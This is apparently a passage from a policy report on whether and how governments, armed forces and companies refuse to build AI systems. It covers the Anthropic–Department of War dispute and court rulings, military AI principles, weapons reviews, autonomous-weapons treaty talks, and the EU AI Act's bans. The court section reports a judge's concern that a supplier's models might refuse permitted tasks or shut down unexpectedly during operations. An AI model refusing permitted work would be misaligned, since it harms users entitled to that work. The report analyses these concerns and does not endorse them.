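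Amodei added that, to the company's knowledge, the exceptions had not held up the armed forces' use of Claude. Anthropic was not well placed to know, since it could not see that use, but that lack of visibility also makes the department's reaction hard to explain as a response to a practical obstacle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave its reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would bind the department "beyond what is in the law", and had grown further when the company claimed an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained the second charge by describing a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to telephone them for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations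 beyond its usage policies. Amodei denied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company wanted any part in operational decisions and said that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

Anthropic and its customer, a government department, argued over who decides. Anthropic wanted the power to issue a refusal that would bind the department, which did not think any supplier should have that power. The authority to decide is also the part of a decision gate that companies find hardest to give away. Axon's ethics board, for instance, had no veto.

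On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the defence department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. It sued on 9 March, in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes.

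The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She pointed out that on the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government had also continued to discuss using Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Neither was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. By then the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and nobody disputed the evidence that the company could not alter Claude or shut it down.

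On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the case under the other statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he also wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed.

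Lin's finding about deployed models only partly addresses that fear. Anthropic cannot change a model it has already delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse. The department's tests before each deployment should catch a crude attempt but might miss a subtle one. In effect, the majority worried that a limit on use might become a limit on design, which is closer to a refusal to build.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the department's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on. This argument has some merit, because an officer would have to judge quickly whether an operation counted as mass surveillance under a contract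 that lawyers might later read differently. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor. Both sides thus seem to allow an outright refusal to sell, and disagree about selling with conditions. The exception is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out but which would have removed the option of refusing too.

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Washington ruling lets the department go on removing Claude from its own systems and barring it from defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by 11 September officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for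 refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

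Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's exceptions apply only to Anthropic's models. The Department of War has said that it will contract only with companies that accept any lawful use, and it has found other suppliers. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, who filed it in their personal capacities. In 2018, Google employees had instead petitioned their own chief executive, who could end the contract.

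## Military principles and weapons reviews

The US defence department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, six years before it told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over it. Other armed forces and groups of states soon followed. Liivoja (2025) compares seven sets of principles in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*. Three come from single countries: the US principles of 2020, Singapore's of 2021, and the five in an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). NATO endorsed six principles in 2021. About 60 states have endorsed a Political Declaration that the United States sponsored in 2023. About as many support the results of two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which led to a Blueprint for Action in 2024. The remaining set is eleven guiding principles from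 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

### The seven sets graded

Liivoja matches up principles on the same subject, such as responsibility, reliability or bias, and finds a good deal of overlap. The subjects do not include whether an armed force should develop a system at all. Liivoja cautions that calling a principle "guiding" is not encouragement to develop a technology.

| Set | Main subjects | Nearest thing to "do not build" | Grade |
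|---|---|---|---|
| US defence department, 2020 | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable AI | None | Silent |
| Singapore's defence ministry, 2021 | Responsible, reliable, robust and safe AI | None | Silent |
| NATO, 2021 | Lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability, reducing bias | Lawfulness | Silent |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, reliability | Some systems may be unethical to use; a separate annex rejects fully autonomous weapons | Mention in the principles, exclusion list in the document as a whole |
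| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2018–2019 | Humanitarian law, human responsibility, risk assessment | A duty to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Mention |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Lawfulness, human judgement, reducing bias and accidents, transparency | Lawfulness | Silent |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Lawfulness, human involvement, reliability, explainability | Lawfulness | Silent |
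| For contrast: French defence ethics committee, 2021 | Autonomy in lethal weapons | Advice against fully autonomous lethal weapons | Exclusion list |

The five "silent" grades are based on the subjects in Liivoja's comparison, so a passing sentence on another subject could raise one of them. Still, the American list is fairly typical of these documents. Its five adjectives all describe a system that somebody has already decided to build. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves after deployment, though the word may suggest a power to refuse the system altogether.

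All four multinational sets of principles require states to develop and use military technology in line with the law. This bears on whether to build a system, since it rules out developing unlawful weapons, but it adds no limit beyond existing law.

In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, on conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The committee therefore considered whether to build a weapon before considering how, which few drafters of military principles have done. Its refusal may have been easy, though, because few generals would want a weapon they could not control. The harder cases are all among the partly autonomous weapons that the committee accepted.

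### The British argument from electricity

The British document stands out because the UK Ministry of Defence explains why it doesn't ask early on whether to build a system. The ministry wants its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and it borrows the AI researcher Andrew Ng's description of AI as the new electricity. People who plan a large electrical system start with what they want it to achieve. They probably know the engineering limits, but they don't delay planning to debate whether a system that uses electricity can be safe. They deal with safety systematically as they design, make, use and dispose of the system, and if necessary they fund more research or change how people operate it. The ministry similarly writes that safe and responsible outcomes with AI come from processes across the whole of defence, whereas "early self-imposed limitations" would risk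 being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated".

This is sensible for much of what an armed force buys. Nobody needs to debate whether a depot should use AI to predict which spare parts it will run out of. The ministry also admits that AI and electricity differ in important ways, but it doesn't ask whether those differences affect the argument.

The ministry's document lists problems that AI raises, including unpredictable behaviour and a "responsibility gap" between a system that makes decisions and the commander who answers for them. Electricity causes neither problem, because it doesn't make decisions.

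The comparison also mistakes what critics object to. People who oppose the electric chair object to its purpose, not to electricity, and a planner who started with "the desired outcome", as the ministry recommends, would face that objection immediately. Likewise, someone who opposes a weapon that picks its own human targets objects to the weapon, whatever technology it uses.

The complaint that early limits go out of date is fair for any limit that depends on what the technology can do. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was one of these, because it would lapse once the models became reliable. An objection to a weapon's purpose doesn't go out of date in this way.

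The UK Ministry of Defence comes close to distinguishing whether to build a system from how to build it. It writes that when a project runs into trouble, the issue "may not lie in 'what' the capability is designed to do" but in how it does it. The ministry therefore says it will use suitable methods to "design out" problems. The word "may" allows that a project's purpose could be the problem, but the passage offers no guidance for teams working on such projects.

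The ministry promises to explore ambitious options for weapons "rather than filtering out ideas or concepts" that are still at an early stage. Two sentences later it concedes that some concepts "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner". These statements are compatible if the ministry expects to learn which concepts are impossible by trying to build them, but by then it is harder to refuse. "Prove impossible" is also a demanding standard, because engineers can nearly always ask for more time. The ministry does not specify who would declare a concept impossible, or when.

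It is more specific about deployment. No system should go into use without clear lines of responsibility, and the designated duty holder, the person who manages a risk to life, should not accept that responsibility unless they are satisfied that they can control the system. This rule establishes who decides and on what basis, and a conscientious officer could use it to stop a deployment. But it applies after the system is finished, and it tests whether someone can control the system, a narrower question than whether anyone should have it.

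The first of the five principles goes furthest, by calling the choice to develop and deploy AI "an ethical one". But the next two sentences mention development only in the case for a system. The ministry writes that it may be unethical to *use* some systems, if the harm to people outweighs the benefits, and that there may be a strong ethical case for the *development and use* of others. A later ministry rulebook, which Liivoja quotes, applies this principle by requiring teams to identify everyone a system could affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on them.

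The UK Ministry of Defence argues against early limits but sets one itself. In an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, it writes that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It also opposes "the creation and use" of systems without meaningful human involvement throughout their lifecycle. This limit covers building as well as use, and it applies before anyone has designed a system, so by the ministry's own reasoning it should be arbitrary. The ministry plainly doesn't think it is, since it grounds the limit in humanitarian law and its own values, and this makes a general objection to early limits hard to maintain.

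The limit is still narrow, because human involvement can mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. Ship defences that fire at incoming missiles faster than the crew could react would be allowed, as the ministry intends. A drone instructed to attack any tank it finds within ten miles might be allowed too.

The ministry also kept this policy apart from its work on ethics. A panel of officials and outside experts helped it develop the five principles, but the panel had no power to make decisions. It took no part in the policy on autonomous weapons, including the decision about which weapon to refuse, although its members included an expert on refusing weapons. He was Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons and is named after the legal rule for reviewing them.

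### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Armed forces had a procedure for asking whether a weapon is acceptable long before they had AI principles. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

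Any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" triggers the review, a phrase broad enough to include a new way of fighting with old equipment. It does not cover most military uses of AI, such as recruitment, logistics and paperwork. Software that helps officers find targets is a borderline case. A state could consider Project Maven's analysis of drone footage a means of warfare and review it, or consider it only a faster way to watch video.

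The review can come very early, because the duty begins with the "study" of a weapon. Britain is therefore legally required to ask at least one question about ideas it is still studying, whatever the ministry thinks about filtering them. But the article doesn't set a date for the review, and a state that waits until it is about to adopt a weapon will find it much harder to give up.

The criterion in a weapons review is legality. The UK Ministry of Defence names the main tests for using AI in armed conflict as distinction (between soldiers and civilians), necessity, humanity and proportionality. These are stricter than most criteria in company principles, and a reviewer can't waive them because a weapon has benefits elsewhere. But a lawful weapon may set off an arms race or make a war more likely, and a legal reviewer has no reason to refuse it for that.

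AI makes the legal question harder to answer. The ministry acknowledges that some systems behave unpredictably in new surroundings and that they are harder to test because they are difficult to interpret. Systems can also keep learning after deployment. The weapon soldiers use may then differ from the one the lawyers approved, and the state would need to review it again.

The treaty makes the state responsible for the review but lets it choose the reviewer, so a defence ministry can review the weapons it wants to buy. The state can't lawfully use a weapon if the law would prohibit every use of it, but if the law would prohibit only some uses, the state can keep the weapon and restrict how its forces use it. An autonomous torpedo might be lawful in the open ocean and unlawful near a busy port, and a reviewer could approve it for the ocean. The ministry writes that it adjusts its operating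 procedures to stay within the law. That is a proper response to a partial prohibition, but it also gives a reviewer under pressure an alternative to rejecting the weapon.

How often reviewers reject a weapon is hard to establish, because Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their findings. In its 2022 document, the ministry describes its reviews as rigorous but doesn't name a weapon that failed one. A short list of failures would be better evidence of rigour than that description.

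### The US review of autonomous weapons

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires a second review, specifically for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credits the United States as the first country to adopt such a detailed policy, in 2012. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

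The 2023 version of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process. SOFREP's *DOD on Killer AI Robots* reports that the directive forbids no particular weapon. It does require some proposed weapons to pass a review by senior officials.

The main triggers for review are a high degree of autonomy and the potential to kill (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to SOFREP, the review does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. The directive also exempts some finished weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles.

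Whether a system is reviewed depends largely on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on that. Traditionally, the weapon is an object, such as a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. If the definition covers only the drone, a department could buy autonomous targeting software separately and never trigger the review.

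The senior review happens twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, when troops receive the weapon. This timing is better than that of most civilian reviews. A refusal before formal development still wastes fairly little money and effort, and the later review can catch a system that turned out differently from the plan. The exemption for experiments weakens the first review a little, because a team may already have a working machine by the time formal development begins, which makes refusal harder.

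The criteria are the weakest part. The main aim of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any decision to use force. Its more concrete requirements include controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. AI in weapons must also be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles. Nearly all of these are standards for how to build an autonomous weapon, so a team that fails one can redesign the controls and apply again. None of the five 2020 principles describes a weapon that the department should do without.

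The senior defence officials who decide have the rank to stop a programme. But Breaking Defense pointed out that the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch counted the waivers among the shortcomings that the department failed to fix in 2023. An armed force probably can't avoid having some such provision, but a bad weapon is most likely to get through when the need is urgent, and a seller can nearly always find a reason to call it urgent.

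The department has revealed too little to tell what happens after a "no". A spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense in 2019 said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. A decade after the directive first appeared, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that nobody in the department had yet triggered the full process. Officials later declined repeatedly to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In the summer of 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

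In the directive's first ten years, no weapon was submitted for review, so none was refused. Breaking Defense saw two possible reasons: either no proposal had the characteristics that trigger a review, or every such proposal had received a waiver. Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, written around 2022, supports the first explanation, that nobody had developed or proposed a weapon that fell under the directive. The directive may still have had an effect. A programme manager could avoid a review by several of the most senior defence officials by keeping an operator in charge of each shot, and some may have done so for that reason. If so, the directive prevented some autonomous weapons without anyone refusing them, but no record would show it.

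### The changes of 2026

The 2020 principles and the directive have come under pressure since the department adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's instructions of 9 January included the policy on suppliers' terms at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

An order about suppliers' contracts leaves the department's own principles in place but limits how a supplier can use them. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier has to treat compliance with the law as sufficient for responsible use, whereas Liivoja reads the multinational sets of principles as treating it as necessary but not sufficient. If the department asks for something that is lawful but arguably breaks one of its five principles, only the department can object.

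On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and, as CSIS notes, requires annual reviews after that. One aim of the update, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 text described here.

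In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Those are the right things to watch, but they mostly concern the later of the two senior reviews. Readers concerned with whether the department builds a weapon should first check whether the revision keeps the review before formal development.

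Congress might settle some of this by law. A statute would be harder to change than a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite whenever a president asks. A Senate committee has approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version of the same defence bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave more of the detail to the department. The Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage.

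### Prohibition and the treaty talks

Governments have mostly discussed banning autonomous weapons separately, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons. A group of government experts under the convention drew up the eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. In the last principle, the group calls the convention an appropriate framework for dealing with autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise calls the expert group its "primary avenue" for the subject.

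Prohibiting weapons by treaty makes sense because a country that gives up a weapon alone may face an enemy that kept it, whereas a treaty can bind both. But this arrangement also lets a defence ministry publish principles about how to build AI and refer questions about whether to build it to the talks in Geneva. Under the convention, those talks proceed by consensus, so one determined government can prevent them from reaching an answer.

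Even a successful protocol might not have covered the development of weapons. The convention's full title refers only to prohibitions or restrictions on the *use* of certain weapons. The British ministry wanted the talks to concentrate on "norms of use and positive obligations". Other governments wanted more, and by May 2023 a group of 14, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, had submitted a draft of a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

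The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters midway through the week. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, followed the drafting in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another sentence would have limited the protocol mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

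The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. At about 2 a.m. the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold says Russia played the leading part that night but also holds the United States responsible for weakening the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to both countries.

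NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that states now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Tired negotiators insisted that this was better than nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could ban development outright, since no single government could block it, but it would not bind countries that did not join.

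## National and international principles

Governments agree on AI principles more easily than on weapons treaties, partly because the principles rarely bind them. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It sets out five principles, on inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later.

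The OECD divides the life of an AI system into phases, from planning and design to retirement. Operators may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running, but the OECD describes no similar decision about whether to start building one. In 2024 its members added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which applies only to systems that already exist. The OECD also calls for risk management in every phase, so a team could conclude during planning that its project was too dangerous, but the OECD doesn't mention that outcome. It does advise governments to help trustworthy systems move from research into deployment.

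### How eleven texts compare

Experts appointed by the European Commission published AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Japan adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI the same year, and Singapore issued a Model AI Governance Framework for companies, which it revised in 2020. In 2021 a Chinese government committee released ethical norms for AI, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and India released AI governance guidelines in 2025.

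Two texts from outside government offer a contrast. A coalition of civil society groups published the Universal Guidelines for AI in October 2018, and a group of academics finished the Montréal Declaration that December.

| Text | Nearest thing to "do not build" | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | People can decommission a harmful system | Silent |
| EU expert group, 2019 | A project with no acceptable trade-off should not proceed "in that form" | Mention |
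| Japan, 2019 | AI must not infringe fundamental rights | Silent |
| Singapore, 2019, revised 2020 | Companies should weigh their aims against the risks before deploying | Mention |
| China, 2021 | No research and development that violates ethics | Mention |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Users should justify choosing AI; no social scoring or mass surveillance | Exclusion list, for use only |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | No developing or deploying AI in certain harmful ways | Exclusion list |
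| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban | Mention |
| India, 2025 | Innovation ranks above restraint, other things being equal | Mention |
| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | No secret profiling, no general-purpose scoring of citizens by governments | Exclusion list |
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | No AI that imposes a way of life on people | Exclusion list |

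The nine governmental texts raise the question of whether to build a system more often than the military principles, most of which don't mention it, but several only hint at it. Singapore's framework counts only because weighing aims against risks implies that the risks are sometimes too great, and most of it concerns how much human involvement a decision needs. The European experts were more direct, writing that if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, a system's development, deployment and use should not proceed "in that form". This is an instruction to stop, although a team can satisfy it by changing the system's form.

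China's norms are unusual in covering research. Under the norms, developers should not engage in AI research and development that violates ethics, and this rule applies before there is any product to sell. But the committee gave no examples of such research, so developers have to judge their own work.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, so it binds the states that join. It requires them to assess whether a ban on certain uses of AI is needed, so a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied with this rule. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use.

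The two texts from outside government name specific things to refuse, and some of their wording covers building a system as well as using it. The Montréal Declaration opposes both developing and using AI to impose a lifestyle through oppressive surveillance. The Universal Guidelines forbid institutions to establish or maintain a secret profiling system. Such rules were easier to write outside government because they mostly asked other people to give something up, whereas a government that signs a ban on scoring citizens might be giving up something it wanted to do.

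### UNESCO's test and India's tie-breaker

UNESCO's recommendation says that people should justify the decision to use AI at all. They should be able to show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights, suits the context and has a rigorous scientific basis. Some products would fail this test. A school that wanted software to judge pupils' attention from their faces would have to show that faces reliably indicate attention, which is doubtful. In the invented city, the police would have to explain why scanning 200,000 people a day was a proportionate way to find a few suspects.

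These are good criteria for a decision gate, and they apply in a broad range of cases, but UNESCO did not specify who should apply the test, at what stage, or what happens to a proposal that fails. The test also covers only the choice to *use* AI, not the choice to build it. A company could build the attention software without any justification and then look for a school to buy it.

The same passage advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation, including some that conduct extensive surveillance of their citizens, which suggests that some did not expect to change their practices. The recommendation has no legal force. It also doesn't define mass surveillance, so a police chief who runs ten thousand cameras can say that the term doesn't apply because the system only looks for criminals.

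Four years later India, one of those 193 states, published a principle that seems to point the other way. The third of seven principles in the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) is headed "Innovation over Restraint". An analysis in The Wire read it as placing speed of deployment ahead of precaution and safeguards for rights, while a press report reposted as LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) listed it as "responsible innovation".

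The full sentence, as given in a Government of India explainer, supports both readings: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker. If a project is clearly likely to hurt more people than it helps, other things are not equal and the sentence doesn't apply. The word "responsible" limits it further. So the guidelines do not call for building a system regardless of the harm, though the heading might suggest that they do.

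The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how much harm a system will do, which is common with new technology. Suppose a ministry wants to use face recognition to check who collects welfare payments, and there is no good evidence of how many people it would wrongly turn away. Under UNESCO's test, the ministry has to justify the system first. In its chapter on the environment, UNESCO also recommends that precaution prevail if there is no evidence that an application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify it. Under India's principle, an official who wants to wait has to explain why. India has endorsed both positions, but the ministry could not follow both in this case.

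It is also unclear whose restraint the drafters meant. The explainer addresses the principle mainly to regulators, who should "actively encourage adoption". A note by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), reports that the ministry's top official said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation. On that reading, the principle is that the state should not hold developers back, and a developer remains free to drop a bad idea. The guidelines count as a mention because they name restraint as an option, even though they rank it second.

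The Indian drafters compare AI with nuclear energy, biotechnology and electricity, which they describe as neither inherently beneficial nor harmful. The British defence ministry had compared AI with electricity to argue against early limits. Nuclear energy is a worse precedent for that argument, because governments license reactors before anyone builds them and most countries have promised by treaty not to make nuclear weapons.

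### The Hiroshima code

The G7's code goes further than UNESCO's recommendation in covering development. Its introduction calls it unacceptable for organisations to develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, particularly harm individuals or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights.

The phrase about "ways" weakens this, because a company can read it as a warning about how to develop a system and conclude that the same system would be fine if developed more carefully. The code then lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks, reporting incidents and investing in security, but none of them is a decision about whether to start. The code is also voluntary, and the developer judges whether a risk is substantial. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model can usually persuade itself that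 its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

The code is therefore a loose exclusion list, about as broad as the Partnership on AI's promise to oppose AI that breaches human rights.

### From principles to law

The EU has turned some exclusions into enforceable law. Social scoring is one example, and the wording on it changed from document to document. In 2018 the Universal Guidelines opposed any general-purpose score that a national government gives its citizens. The EU's expert group listed the scoring of citizens as a concern in 2019, and UNESCO advised against social scoring in 2021. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, banned it.

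The legal ban on social scoring is narrower than the principles because it applies only if a score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A lender can still score borrowers on their repayments. The narrower ban gives a court definite questions to answer, whereas nobody could have sued a government for breaching UNESCO's one line on the subject.

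Article 5 of the act bans practices that the EU considers an unacceptable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise the original eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers added two more in 2026.

| Banned practice | Main limits of the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
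| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same as above |
| Social scoring | Must lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Must rely solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Scraping must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
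| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexuality and similar traits | Some labelling and filtering of lawful datasets allowed |
| Live remote identification of people in public by police | Allowed for certain victims, threats and suspects |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person (added 2026) | Allowed with that person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material (added 2026) | Exceptions under national law, such as for criminal investigations |

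A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Few principles documents include any penalty.

The 2026 additions came about in an untidy way. The European Commission has to review the list every year, and its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the first review. When the Commission consulted the member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need for changes, mainly because the bans were only three months old. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission also reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents and found a gap. Tools that make sexual images of real people, including children, were doing serious harm.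 The ban on manipulation did not cover these tools because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

The Commission published this in May 2026, when lawmakers were already dealing with the problem. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, traces the ban to March 2026, when member states and the European Parliament each added a version to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the bans and should have used the annual review, which existed for this purpose. The procedural objection is fair, though the review had taken a year to identify a harm that was already widespread. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

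The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of the new bans. Nobody may sell a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden images, whatever safeguards it has. A general image generator that could foreseeably be made to produce them is legal if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse. Lawmakers therefore decided whether an app that undresses people in photographs should be on the market, but regulated how to build a general model.

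### What Article 5 leaves open

Even an app that digitally undresses people is legal to build under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans only placing prohibited systems on the EU market, putting them into service, and using them. The Commission's guidelines define placing on the market as making a system available in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service covers supplying a system to its first user and a developer's own first use. A ministry that writes its own social scoring software is therefore still subject to the ban, but it does not violate Article 5 if it leaves the software unused on a server.

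The act deliberately does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission explains that developers may experiment with techniques that would be illegal manipulation in a consumer product. It adds that studying people's responses to deceptive AI can make later systems safer. In an explanatory note to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers likewise wrote that the ban on intimate images "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and video.

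The EU AI Act places some limits on the freedom to develop AI systems. A town that wants to try live face recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival is testing in real-world conditions, so it must comply with the act or use one of its special testing schemes. The ban on scraping faces also restricts how developers gather data, though they can still train the same software on photographs obtained legally.

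The reason for this design is probably partly legal. Most of the bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a system that nobody has offered is not yet in a market. The design is also practical, because inspectors can check what a company sells much more easily than what it tries out in a laboratory, and a ban on sales removes most of the reason to finish a product.

The last argument works only if the company has nowhere else to sell. EDRi points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited inside the EU. A European firm could build software that reads office workers' emotions and sell it to an employer on another continent. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency could lawfully buy a system that no police force may use.

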